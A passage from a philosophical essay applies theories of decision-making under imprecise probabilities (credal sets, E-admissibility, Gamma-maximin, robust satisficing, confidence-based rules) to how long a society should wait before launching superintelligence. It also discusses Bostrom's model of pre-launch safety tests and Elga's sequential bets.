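Caution and inertia keep the credal set and add a rule for choosing among the permitted delays. A society could instead pick a single probability function and maximise expected survival under it. In case 1, where every delay from 7.9 to 30.1 years is E-admissible, spreading the probability evenly over hazards from 0.001 to 0.01 makes 13.6 years the only best delay.

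People who favour choosing a single probability function disagree about whether it should replace the credal set as a representation of what the society believes. Some think it should, and that the credal set was a mistake. Others think the society can keep the credal set as its beliefs and use the single function only to make decisions.

### Precise belief from the start

The claim that probabilities should be precise is weaker than the claim that the evidence always picks out one correct number, though the two are easily confused. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, defends only the claim that precise probabilities are always rationally permissible, and doesn't say that evidence fixes which ones a person must have.

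Her main argument is that credal sets are also open to the charge of arbitrariness. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Asked how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste, a defender of credal sets says that any single number would be arbitrary and might answer "anything from 0.2 to 0.8". But why 0.8 and not 0.80001? If the evidence is too vague to support one number, it is hard to see how it could support two exact endpoints.

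Case 1 has this problem too. If the society lowers the smallest hazard it takes seriously from 0.001 to 0.0001, the longest E-admissible delay rises from 30.1 to 53 years, while the best delay under an even spread over the hazard rises only from 13.6 to 14.5 years. So a society that can't justify its lower limit has more reason to worry if it uses the set of probability functions than if it uses the even spread.

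A defender of credal sets could reply that several sets are permissible on the same evidence. Carr answers that one can then say the same of precise functions, so the argument for sets fails. Another reply is to include every probability from 0 to 1 in the set unless one knows the objective chance. But people almost never know objective chances, so they could hardly ever be more confident of one hypothesis than of another. In the timing problem, a society that admitted every hazard from zero upwards would have no maximum permitted delay.

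Carr thinks that a society with a precise probability but thin evidence should be uncertain about which probabilities the evidence supports. The society might think it 50% likely that the hazard is above 0.55% a year, and also be very unsure whether 50% is a reasonable figure. Carr thinks even an ideal reasoner can be unsure which probability function is rational. Levi discusses a different doubt, about which function is true.

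She uses this distinction against James Joyce, a philosopher who defends credal sets. Joyce considers a coin of unknown bias. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible biases implies that a hundred tosses will give fewer than 17 heads with probability 17/101, which is very slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether anyone's evidence could justify preferring a bet on the coin to a bet on the die. Carr agrees that it may not, but she says a person can have that probability without being sure that the evidence justifies it.

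This seems a fair answer to the complaint that precise probabilities claim too much, but it gives a society less help in choosing a launch date. On what Carr calls the most conservative view, a person acts on the probability they have, regardless of any doubts about whether it is rational. She also declines to say which precise probabilities are rational on poor evidence, because she thinks we should withhold judgement about that. If every function in case 1's credal set were a rational starting point, societies with the same evidence could each have one best date and still launch anywhere from 7.9 to 30.1 years from now.

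### One function for the purpose of acting

The philosopher Sarah Moss keeps the credal set. In 2015 she proposed that people with imprecise beliefs must "identify with" one precise probability when they act, and then do what is best according to it. She was replying to Elga, who had used a pair of bets to argue that no plausible rule lets imprecise beliefs guide action. In one of her examples, a woman has to decide whether her elderly mother would be happier living with her or with her sister. The evidence doesn't settle the question, but after agonising, the woman concludes that her mother would be happier with her, and she makes other choices on that basis. The next morning, with no new evidence, she has second thoughts. Moss regards this as an ordinary and rational change of mind.

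She says little about what identifying consists in. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz (2022) argues that identifying is a case of acceptance, which means taking something for granted in a particular inquiry whether or not one believes it. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent in order to defend them. A physics student who knows that Newton's laws are false can accept them to work out where a projectile will land. Belief aims at truth and shouldn't change with the setting, but what someone accepts can properly depend on practical considerations and differ between inquiries.

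On this account, a society that identifies with a hazard of 0.28% a year accepts that figure in choosing a launch date, while still believing that the hazard is between 0.1% and 1%. At 0.28%, a delay of about 20 years is best, so the society should wait that long.

Levi's rule also permits 20 years, but acceptance makes a difference when a further question comes up within the same decision. In the earlier case, a rival state offers help with a launch in year 10. With a credal set, the society could take help worth 2 percentage points or turn it down. If the society has accepted a hazard of 0.28%, it can no longer treat the two dates as noncomparable, so it should take any help worth more than about 1.9 points and refuse anything less.

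Lennertz holds that it is usually irrational to accept a probability outside the range one believes, and fickle to keep switching between probabilities within one inquiry. A planning minister, for example, shouldn't assume a hazard of 1% when arguing against a long wait and 0.1% when arguing against an early launch. But the society could, as on Levi's view, use a different figure for its pandemic defences if that really is a separate inquiry.

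The first limit has exceptions. Someone whose evidence makes rain between 51.073% and 54.924% likely can accept 50% because it is easier to work with and won't affect whether they take an umbrella. Lennertz's more interesting exception is a person who knows that their evidence makes it either 1% or 99% likely that their team won last night, but can't work out which. They will win $100 for guessing the result correctly, and they can pay $20 to ask a friend who knows. On either probability, guessing immediately has an expected value of $99 and asking first is worth $80, so asking is never best. If they accept a probability of 50%, guessing is worth $50 and they should ask, which is surely sensible.

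The society that consults two experts is in a similar position if its set contains no mixtures of their opinions. It could accept even odds on the two experts, and so choose the 13.9-year delay that E-admissibility rules out, without claiming that even odds were among its beliefs.

Moss thinks there may be no rule for choosing which figure to accept, and Lennertz doesn't offer a full theory. One of Lennertz's examples, from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is a building project in which each subcontractor gives a range of prices and the planner budgets for the top of every range. That is prudent, but the figure the planner accepts is not an estimate of the cost. Similarly, a society that accepts a hazard of 1% a year because it fears waiting too long has chosen that figure out of caution. It will launch at 7.9 years, the Gamma-maximin date. This is fine if the society explains how it chose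 the figure, but a public that hears "we assume 1% a year" may well take it for the experts' best guess.

Moss thinks it makes no real difference whether we say that a person has a precise probability or identifies with one. Lennertz disagrees, because on his account the imprecise belief remains throughout and only the working assumption changes. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) discusses an intermediate possibility called mind-making, in which people who are forced to act make a genuine judgement on an arbitrary basis. A society that made up its mind in this way would come to believe the hazard was 0.28%. Lennertz's account seems truer to the evidence, which hasn't changed just because the society needs a date.

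### Bostrom's model of safety tests

Bostrom represents deep uncertainty with a precise probability function in a later part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and assigns each level a prior probability of one-seventh.

Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can work on the system itself, so safety improves quickly at first. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the researchers run a test. A system whose true risk is r at the time of the test fails with probability r and otherwise passes.

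Suppose safety work has just cut all seven possible risks by a fifth, so that they average 40%. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, the average falls to 24% if the system passes the next test and rises to 64% if it fails. One test can therefore change the average a good deal, but Bostrom says the tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk and are better at identifying systems that are "clearly terrible".

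The decision-maker doesn't choose a launch date in advance. They choose a policy, which specifies for each possible run of test results whether to launch or keep working. Bostrom computes the policy with the highest expected utility, where utility depends on the discounted, quality-adjusted life-years of people now alive. He then compares it with the best a decision-maker could do with the same prior and no tests. The launch times below are average years after a capable system first exists, and ordinary progress is the yearly rate before that point and during the five-year period:

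| Years until a capable system exists | Ordinary progress | Launch without tests | Launch with tests | Risk without tests | Risk with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 | 5.05 | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 | 4.23 | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 | 3.23 | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 | 3.03 | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.30 | 2.05 | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
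| 10 | 10% | 1.30 | 1.09 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 | 0.93 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing raises expected utility in all eight scenarios. It lengthens the average wait in four and shortens it in the other four. In the second row, the decision-maker with tests launches two years earlier on average, at a slightly higher average risk, and still does better because the wait depends on how dangerous the system is. With tests, the wait averages 1.6 years if the initial risk was really 1% and 6.1 years if it was 99%. Without tests, it is 6.3 years in either case.

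Most of the gains are small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He also points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers will let the results change what they do.

A society with a credal set could also run tests and respond to them. But each function in its set would have its own best policy, so the society would have to choose among policies as it now has to choose among dates. If the set contained every distribution over the seven levels, the society would also face belief inertia, because no test result would change the functions that assign probability 1 to a single level. Bostrom's decision-maker has one policy and always learns something from a test, but everything it concludes depends on giving each of the seven levels a probability of one-seventh.

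### Whether a neutral prior exists

A prior that gives every level of risk the same probability still depends on which levels are chosen. Four of Bostrom's seven are at 5% or below or at 95% or above, so his prior gives a 57% probability that the risk is in one of those ranges. An even spread over all the percentages from 1 to 99 gives only 8%. Both priors give an average initial risk of 50%, but a test result changes the average less under the even spread. With that prior, the test described above would move the average risk from 40% to 31% after a pass and 53% after a fail, compared with 24% and 64% on Bostrom's prior.

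Spreading probability evenly over a different quantity can give an average risk other than 50%. If the society spreads its probability evenly over the logarithm of the risk, so that a risk between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 10% and 20%, the average risk is 21%. If it uses the logarithm of the chance of success instead, the average risk is 79%. In Binder's formula, an uncertain initial risk affects the best delay only through its average. With λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, the best delay is therefore 31 years if the society uses the logarithm of the risk, 39 years if it uses Bostrom's prior, and 44 years if it uses the logarithm of the chance of success.

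The same difficulty arises with the hazard in case 1. Each prior in the next table covers exactly the hazards from 0.001 to 0.01 and is uniform when the hazard is expressed in some natural way.

| Probability spread evenly over | Chance that the hazard is above 0.55% a year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly hazard | 50% | 13.6 years |
| The chance of a catastrophe within a century | 39% | 14.9 years |
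| The logarithm of the yearly hazard | 26% | 17.0 years |
| The average time until a catastrophe | 9% | 21.1 years |

One might defend the logarithmic prior by arguing that the society is unsure even of the hazard's order of magnitude. This prior also has the advantage of being the same whether one starts from the yearly hazard or from the average time until a catastrophe. But it isn't neutral about the chance of a catastrophe within a century, which is probably what a government would ask its experts about. It is also sensitive to the lower limit on the hazard. If that limit is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the best delay rises from 17 to 23 years.

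So even a society that wants a neutral prior has to choose which quantity to be neutral about, and its evidence doesn't determine that choice. People who want an early launch will tend to talk about yearly hazards, while people who want to wait will prefer to talk about the centuries that might pass before a catastrophe. Carr acknowledges that objections of this sort are a serious problem for the principle of indifference, on which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any. Her position doesn't depend on the principle, since she doesn't claim to know which precise probabilities are rational.

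### An arbitrary choice made openly

A defender of precision can admit that the choice of prior is partly arbitrary and still recommend choosing one. Suppose the society announces that it will spread its probability evenly over the logarithm of the hazard, and will use the resulting function for its launch date, its pandemic defences and anything else the hazard affects. Its decisions will then be consistent with each other. Critics can see which assumption produced the 17-year delay and work out what follows from a different one.

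The society can also revise its probabilities by a fixed rule as it learns more. If new evidence ruled out every hazard above 0.5% a year and gave no other information, the best delay would become about 19 years for a society that began with an even spread over the yearly hazard, 21 years with an even spread over its logarithm, and 23 years with an even spread over the average time until a catastrophe. The evidence would narrow the gap between the shortest and longest of these delays from more than seven years to about four, so a bad choice at the start would matter less.

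The choice of probability function may not matter very much even at the start. On the prior that is even over the yearly hazard, launching at 21.1 years instead of 13.6 lowers the expected chance of survival by 1.1 percentage points. On the prior that is even over the average time until a catastrophe, launching at 13.6 years instead of 21.1 lowers it by 0.9 points. The best delays under the two even spreads over safety progress are further apart, at 44 and 63 years, but if the society adopts either spread and launches on the other's date, its expected chance of survival falls by only about half a point.

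This is perhaps the best argument for simply picking a reasonable prior, but it relies on the priors in question to measure the loss from a mistake. If the hazard is actually 1% a year, launching at 21.1 years gives a 79% chance of survival, five percentage points below the best available. Someone who thinks the evidence leaves that possibility open, without giving it a particular probability, won't be reassured by an average that gives it little weight.

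Consistency is also a weak requirement. A society that is certain the hazard is 1% makes consistent decisions, as does one that is certain it is 0.1%, and neither would ever revise its view. Openness does more to guard against a self-serving choice, especially if the society fixes its prior before anyone has calculated the date. But a government that publishes its prior will soon have to say what date follows from each of the obvious alternatives. Once it has published 13.6, 14.9, 17 and 21.1 years and admitted that it has no evidence for preferring one prior to another, it has in effect reported a credal set, along with the function it has decided to act on. That is close to Lennertz's position. Carr would have to say that the government also believes one of the four priors.

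## Giving some probability functions in the set more weight

A society can decline to settle on one probability function and still think that some functions in its credal set deserve more weight than others. E-admissibility ignores these differences, so one extreme combination of inputs is enough to make the 117.6-year delay in case 2 E-admissible.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that under E-admissibility and maximality, a single function can make an option permissible even if the option does badly on nearly all the others. They object similarly to Gamma-maximin, which evaluates each option only by the function on which it does worst. Permitting only the options that are best on every function would be no improvement, since no date in case 1 would qualify. The natural remedy is to consider how much of the set supports each date.

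### Measuring the support for a date

Jansen and colleagues propose two measures. Both are based on an option's region, which is all the probability functions in the credal set that give the option the highest expected value.

- The maximal extent is the greatest distance between two functions in the region. One way to define the distance is as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two functions give to any one state.
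- The uniform extent is the room for movement in every direction. It is the largest number ε for which some function in the region passes the following test: one can raise or lower the probability of any state by ε, spread the opposite change evenly over the other states, and still be in the region.

If the set represents a committee of experts, the maximal extent shows how far two of them can disagree about the probabilities while agreeing on the best option. But a long, thin region can have the same maximal extent as a much larger one. The uniform extent distinguishes the two, though it can understate the size of a large region that is narrow in one direction. Jansen and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both measures.

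Jansen and colleagues try the measures on an investor choosing among ten stocks, whose returns depend on which of five economic scenarios occurs. Only two stocks are E-admissible. Their maximal extents are 0.152 and 0.2, which favours the second, but both have a uniform extent of 0.025. A third stock, the Gamma-maximin choice, is not E-admissible, but they suggest one could argue for preferring it to both because it comes so close.

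Launch dates cause a difficulty that stocks don't, because there is a continuum of them. Suppose the society in case 1 includes every mixture of its two experts' opinions. Each date from 7.9 to 30.1 years is then best on exactly one mixture, so every date has an extent of zero. To get any ranking, the society has to draw up a short list. The table gives the maximal extents for a list of five dates, and again after the society adds years 8 and 12. (With two states the uniform extent is always half the maximal extent, so it gives the same ranking.)

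| Launch date | Extent with five dates | Extent with seven dates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | not listed | 0.12 |
| 10 years | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 12 years | not listed | 0.17 |
| 15 years | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 20 years | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 25 years | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 30 years | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Year 10 has the most support on the short list, but year 15 has the most on the longer one, even though the hazard is the same. This is because the two new dates cover parts of what was year 10's region and a smaller part of year 15's. Extents may be useful for comparing a few quite different policies, but I wouldn't use them to choose among many possible dates.

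### Doing well enough on much of the set

Mogensen and Thorstad compare this problem to vote-splitting. Suppose 60% of an electorate prefers a mix of a carbon tax and subsidies, and 40% prefers the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix, the majority may split evenly between them, letting the tax alone win with 40%. Under approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, supporters of one mix would presumably vote for the other too.

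The domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966, corresponds to plurality voting. It chooses the option that is best on the largest share of the probability functions. Robust satisficing corresponds to approval voting and chooses the option that is good enough on the largest share. It comes from Robust Decision Making, a method for long-term planning that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation. In one application, analysts compared climate policies across 1,611 combinations of economic and climate assumptions to look for a policy that never did much worse than the best available.

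Both rules need a way to measure shares of the set. Suppose, for simplicity, that the set contains only the functions in case 1 that are certain of a particular hazard, one for each value from 0.001 to 0.01, and that a government must choose only between launching before year 14 and launching later. If it gives equal weight to equal ranges of the hazard, the best date falls before year 14 on about 53% of these functions, and the domain criterion favours launching early. If it gives equal weight to equal ranges of the logarithm of the hazard, the share is about 28.5%, and the criterion favours launching later. The same problem of choosing a scale arose with uniform and logarithmic priors.

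Robust satisficing does better here. Suppose a date is good enough at a given hazard if it gives at least a 90% chance of survival.

| Survival that is good enough | Date chosen | Highest hazard at which it is good enough | Share of the set, hazard measured evenly | Share of the set, logarithm measured evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 9.2 years | 0.86% a year | 85% | 94% |
| 90% | 16.5 years | 0.40% a year | 33% | 60% |
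| 95% | 26.7 years | 0.14% a year | 4% | 15% |

The same date is chosen on either scale, although the shares differ. A date that is good enough at one hazard is also good enough at every lower hazard, so the date that remains good enough up to the highest hazard has the largest share on both scales. This result depends on having only one uncertain input. If the initial risk were uncertain too, a longer delay would be good enough at higher initial risks but only at lower hazards, and the choice of scale could change which date is chosen.

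The threshold does matter, because raising it from 84.0% to 96.1% moves the chosen date through the entire permitted range, from 7.9 to 30.1 years. So the rule narrows the range only for a society that already knows how high a chance of survival it wants to secure. A threshold below 84.0% leaves several dates tied. At 80%, every delay from zero to 19.4 years is good enough at every hazard, including some delays that E-admissibility and maximality rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad would let the society discard those delays on other grounds, because they suggest treating robust satisficing as necessary for a rational choice but don't claim that it is sufficient.

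Users of Robust Decision Making usually define "good enough" by regret, the shortfall from the best option available. This definition has some appeal in case 1, where a delay of 15 years comes within two percentage points of the best date at every hazard. But an option's regret depends on the other options available. Once the rival state offers its two-point bonus for year 10, the 15-year delay falls 3.6 points short of the best option at a hazard of 0.01, so it is no longer good enough at that hazard, even if the society declines the offer.

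A fixed threshold avoids this. With a threshold of 90%, the offer would make year 10 win, but it couldn't make any of the other losing dates win. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to prefer fixed thresholds, since planners can divide a policy into versions more or less as they like. They add that a catastrophe is just as bad if nobody could have prevented it, which also counts against measuring how bad it is by regret.

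They concede that approval voting may be better than plurality voting without being better than every other method. One alternative is to look for a date that wins a majority against each rival. Such a date exists in case 1, because the survival curves are single-peaked. It is the best date for the middle hazard, and it again depends on the scale. It is 13.4 years if the society measures the hazard evenly and 18.8 years if it uses the logarithm.

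### Whether the measure is a probability in disguise

A society that says 53% of its functions support an early launch seems to have a probability distribution over them. If it does, Savage's argument applies and the set reduces to a single function, whose best date under the even measure is 13.6 years. Mogensen and Thorstad take the objection seriously and think it implausible that evidence too poor to support precise probabilities for events could support them for the probability functions themselves.

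They could reply that a measure on the set need not be a probability. Probabilities apply to a collection of possibilities exactly one of which is true. If the right response to poor evidence is the whole credal set, as Levi also held, then no function in it is the true one, so the measure can't be the probability that a given function is true.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Writers on long-term planning often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one function is correct and nobody knows which. The measure may also appeal to us only because we tacitly treat it as a probability. And analysts in this tradition more often count states of the world than probability functions. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer when states are counted, because exactly one state is true.

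Case 1 has this last problem. Each function counted assigns probability 1 to one hazard, and exactly one hazard is true, so an even measure over the functions looks very much like an even prior over the hazard. The reply works better for the mixtures of two experts' opinions, because there are no true odds between the experts. But then it is less clear why a larger share should count for more. If the share isn't a probability of being right, the society needs some other reason to care about it, and the analogy with voting provides one only if each function has a claim to an equal vote.

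### Confidence and stakes

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2019), the philosopher and economist Brian Hill replaces the single credal set with a series of sets, each inside the next, a structure that requires no measure. The decision-maker is more confident in a judgement if it is true of every function in a larger set. Smaller sets support more definite judgements, but the decision-maker holds these with less confidence. Hill compares this to a scientific community in which the leading scientists all agree on a claim, but researchers as a whole all agree only on a weaker one.

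Which set applies depends on the stakes. The more important the decision, the more confidence a person needs in a belief before relying on it. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, illustrates this with an urn of black and white balls. Fifteen balls have been drawn, each replaced before the next draw, and nine were black. It seems reasonable to accept a bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white, but to have no settled view about one that wins $1.5 million and loses $1 million. The odds are the same, but fifteen draws may be enough evidence for the small bet and too little for the large one.

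Suppose the society in case 1 has a best guess of 0.3% a year for the hazard, and has increasing confidence in three wider ranges. Hill's approach works with various decision rules, and the table applies two of them to each set.

| Hazards in the set | E-admissible delays | Gamma-maximin date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year only | 19.3 years | 19.3 years |
| 0.2% to 0.5% | 14.4 to 23.2 years | 14.4 years |
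| 0.1% to 1% | 7.9 to 30.1 years | 7.9 years |
| 0.01% to 3% | now to 53.0 years | now |

If the stakes require only the second set, the permitted range shrinks from 22 years to about nine. The society needs only to rank its judgements by confidence, for instance by saying that it is more confident that the hazard is below 1% than that it is above 0.2%. Hill stresses that experts can make such comparisons more easily than they can put numbers on their confidence. The society doesn't have to say that 0.2% to 0.5% is the only reasonable range, or give that range a probability. Since there are no numbers to average, it can't be forced back to a single function. But Carr's question about exact endpoints still applies, and the society now has to answer it for every set in the series.

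Hill shows that this approach is no more open to a Dutch book than a single credal set is, even though it lets beliefs count in some decisions and not in others. If someone knows that at least 10 of an urn's 100 balls are black, it isn't obviously irrational for them to be willing to pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, but much more than 10 cents for a bet that pays $1.

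### When the stakes could hardly be higher

The rule about stakes seems to make confidence useless for the timing problem. If human survival depends on the launch date, the society should presumably use its widest set, and with that set E-admissibility permits anything from launching now to waiting 53 years. The narrower sets would help only with decisions that matter less.

Hill answers in part that more caution is appropriate when more is at stake, but he denies that the stakes alone determine which set to use. Two people with the same beliefs, facing the same billion-dollar bet, may differ in how much confidence they require, and he treats this as a difference in values. For public decisions, he recommends that experts report how confident they are in each judgement and that policymakers decide how much confidence to require. A government could then accept that the stakes are enormous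 and still plan on a hazard of 0.2% to 0.5%.

This division of labour is attractive because the government can't tell from a single range of "0.1% to 1%" how much of the width comes from the evidence and how much from the experts' caution. But under Hill's rule, the government can't use a smaller set for a decision with higher stakes. If it uses the 0.1% to 1% range to plan its pandemic defences, and it thinks the stakes of the launch are higher, it has to use at least that range for the launch.

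Hill leaves open how to measure the stakes in a choice between two dates, but lists several possibilities. If the stakes depend on the worst outcome either date could have, every choice of date has the highest stakes, since any date could end in catastrophe. Another possibility is to use the largest difference the choice could make in any one state. If each hazard counts as a state, choosing between 7.9 and 30.1 years can change the chance of survival by almost 11 percentage points, while choosing between 10 and 14 years can change it by only two. The society might therefore rely on its 0.2% to 0.5% range for the second choice and prefer 14 years, which is better at every hazard in that range, although two percentage points is still a substantial change in the chance of human survival.

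Hill distinguishes two strategies for people who have to choose without enough confidence. They can rely only on the beliefs that meet the required standard, as a government does when it bases its climate policy on scientific certainties alone. Or they can act on hunches, as an entrepreneur does when backing a venture on a gut feeling. If the stakes require the 0.1% to 1% range, a society following the first strategy could use Gamma-maximin and launch at 7.9 years. A society that acted on its best guess of 0.3% would launch at 19.3 years.

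Hill thinks it may seem irresponsible to rely entirely on hunches where many lives are at stake, if one can avoid it. But the society could first use its more confident beliefs to rule out every date before 7.9 years or after 30.1, and then use the narrower range only to choose among the remaining dates. The narrower range can't include a date that the wider one excludes, because every function in the smaller set is also in the larger. The society would therefore never favor a hunch over a belief it holds with more confidence.

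## What happens when the decision is reopened each year

A government can set a launch date 20 years away, but it or its successor will review the date next year and may change it. E-admissibility can permit several dates at each review, and the dates chosen in different years may be best on different probability functions. A series of permitted choices might then produce a plan that nobody would have picked at the start.

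### Elga's two bets

The best-known version of this worry comes from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), which describes two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person who cares only about money must decide whether to take Bet A and then, immediately afterwards, whether to take Bet B. They know in advance that they will be offered both bets and that their opinion about H won't change in between.

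Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, whether or not it rains, while refusing both brings nothing. Nobody who maximises expected value with a precise probability would refuse both, because Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability of H is below 60%, and Bet B does if it is above 40%. But if a person's probabilities for H run from 10% to 80%, Bet A has a negative expected value on some of their probability functions and Bet B does on others. If E-admissibility is applied to one bet at a time, it permits them to refuse each bet and so give up a certain $5. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational and concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities.

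Elga acknowledges that Levi, who lets people follow different functions in separate decisions, had seen this consequence and accepted it. That freedom is harder to accept for two bets that the person knows are about to arrive one after the other than for a launch date and a defence budget that nobody considers together.

The person could avoid the problem by following a stricter rule and betting as if the probability of H were 45%, the midpoint of the range. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to show that a ticket paying $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45.

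Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, sets out three requirements behind Elga's argument:

- A rule for credal sets must not permit exactly what some single probability function would permit in every decision.
- It must not permit the person to refuse both bets.
- It must treat Bet B in the same way whether the person has just refused Bet A or never had the chance to take it.

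The last requirement, separability, rules out the obvious repair of forming a plan for both bets and sticking to it. Under such a plan, someone who had refused Bet A would have to accept Bet B, while someone offered only Bet B could refuse it, even though both people have the same beliefs and stand to win or lose the same amounts. Another repair, shrinking the person's credal set once they have acted on the first bet, also violates separability, and it changes their beliefs without new evidence about the weather.

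Sud answers that separability stops people from looking back but still lets them look ahead. When deciding on Bet A, the person can foresee that they will later feel free to refuse Bet B. Refusing Bet A could therefore leave them with nothing, while accepting it guarantees an acceptable pair of choices whatever they do next, so they should accept. This rule, which Sud calls Forward Looking, satisfies all three requirements in Elga's case. Oddly, it makes the order of the offers matter. If Bet B had come first, the person would have had to accept that one instead.

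Sud thinks Elga's original argument fails but can be repaired, and so does not claim to have successfully defended credal sets. In the same paper, Sud constructs a more elaborate series of choices that is harder to get through safely, and concludes that Forward Looking works only in a limited range of cases.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues that Elga makes a different mistake by calculating the value of Bet A as if Bet B didn't exist. If H is true, Bet A alone loses $10, but Bet A followed by Bet B gains $5, so the value of accepting Bet A depends on how likely the person is to accept Bet B afterwards.

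This makes a difference for Gamma-maximin. If the person has accepted Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees $5, while stopping there has a lowest expected value of minus $5. If they have refused Bet A, Bet B alone has a lowest expected value of minus $7.50, so they would refuse it too. Someone who foresees this accepts Bet A and then Bet B. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule against Elga's objection, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the rule avoids it. He adds that the rule has the awkward result of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

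Chandler's correction helps E-admissibility less. If refusing Bet A doesn't affect the chance of accepting Bet B later, the prospect of Bet B adds the same amount to the value of accepting Bet A as to the value of refusing it. So refusing Bet A is still best for someone who gives H a probability of 80%. Chandler finds that at least one well-known rule for credal sets satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, but that the most permissive rules violate even that version.

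Elga admits he has no further argument for his main premise and can only invite readers to share it. Chandler thinks this is too little to justify giving up credal sets, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also consider his assumptions too strong. Still, the premise is hard to deny in this case, because the person knew from the beginning that the $5 was available and learned nothing that gave them a reason to forgo it.

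### A safety programme that nobody uses

A launch decision can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the society in case 1, which knows only that the hazard is between 0.1% and 1% a year, can also buy a safety programme today. The programme lowers the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points whatever happens later, perhaps because it takes money away from pandemic defences. It also halves the transition risk, but only for launches from year 20 onwards.

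| Plan | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.003 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't buy, launch at 7.9 years | 90.2% | 88.8% | 84.0% |
| Buy, launch at 7.9 years | 90.1% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Don't buy, launch at 30.1 years | 96.1% | 90.5% | 73.3% |
| Buy, launch at 23.1 years | 96.6% | 92.3% | 78.5% |

The best plan is to buy the programme and launch at 23.1 years if the hazard is 0.1%, but to skip the programme and launch at 7.9 years if the hazard is 1%. Buying the programme is better only if the hazard is below about 0.59%.

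Today's government uses the lower figure and buys the programme, which E-admissibility permits because buying is part of the best plan given that figure. After 7.9 years, a new government uses the higher figure. From that point, launching at once gives a 90.9% chance of survival if the hazard is 1%, while waiting until year 20 for the programme to take effect gives 87.4%. The new government launches, which E-admissibility also permits. But the society has then bought a programme it never used, and it would have done 0.1 points better, at every hazard in the interval, by launching on the same day without it.

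The loss is small because the programme takes away little. A programme that took away 0.6 points would still be worth adopting at the lowest hazard, so the society could waste six times as much without ever making a choice that the rule forbids.

Sud's advice to look ahead doesn't help here, because declining the programme isn't safe either. Later governments may wait as long as 30.1 years, and launching between year 20 and year 30.1 is worse without the programme than with it, at every hazard. Whether or not the society adopts the programme today, a later government can make that choice part of a plan that is worse than some alternative on every function in the set.

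Chandler's point is more useful. A government that is sure its successor will launch at 7.9 years regardless should not buy the programme, because on every function buying has a cost and no benefit. If it is sure the successor will wait until at least year 20, it should buy. The difficulty is that today's government usually can't tell what its successor will do about a launch eight or twenty years away.

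If the society instead treats the purchase and the date as a single decision, E-admissibility permits only two kinds of plan. The society can decline the programme and launch between 7.9 and about 12.8 years from now, or buy it and launch between 20 and 23.1 years from now. It can no longer buy the programme and then launch early.

### Postponing one year at a time

In case 1, E-admissibility prevents a society that reviews the date each year from postponing the launch forever, which is perhaps a more common fear. At each annual review from year 8 to year 29, the society may launch or wait. In year 30 it must launch, as must the society that waits by default.

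The limit stays in place because the best date according to each function doesn't change merely because time passes. Take someone who starts with even odds on hazards of 0.1% and 1%, and so prefers to launch 13.9 years from the start. Ten years of survival make the lower hazard more probable, but they still prefer the same date because their original calculation already allowed for that. The credal set in case 1 also stays the same, because updating every distribution over the interval on the society's survival gives back the same set.

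A society that postponed whenever it was permitted to would launch after about 30 years. Waiting that long is the best plan if the hazard is 0.1%, so the whole series of delays is permitted, as is each delay on its own.

All this assumes that each review gives credit for the safety work already done. In case 1, E-admissibility permits a launch once the current transition risk has fallen to 9.1% and requires one once it has fallen to about 1%. Suppose instead that the assessors put the current risk at 20% at every review and expect it to fall by a tenth a year from then on. For every hazard in the interval, each review then finds that waiting is better than launching, and the best launch date is again 7.9 to 30.1 years away, so the society is never permitted to launch. Its chance of surviving a century of waiting is 90% if the hazard is 0.1% and 37% if it is 1%, and the background danger continues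 after that.

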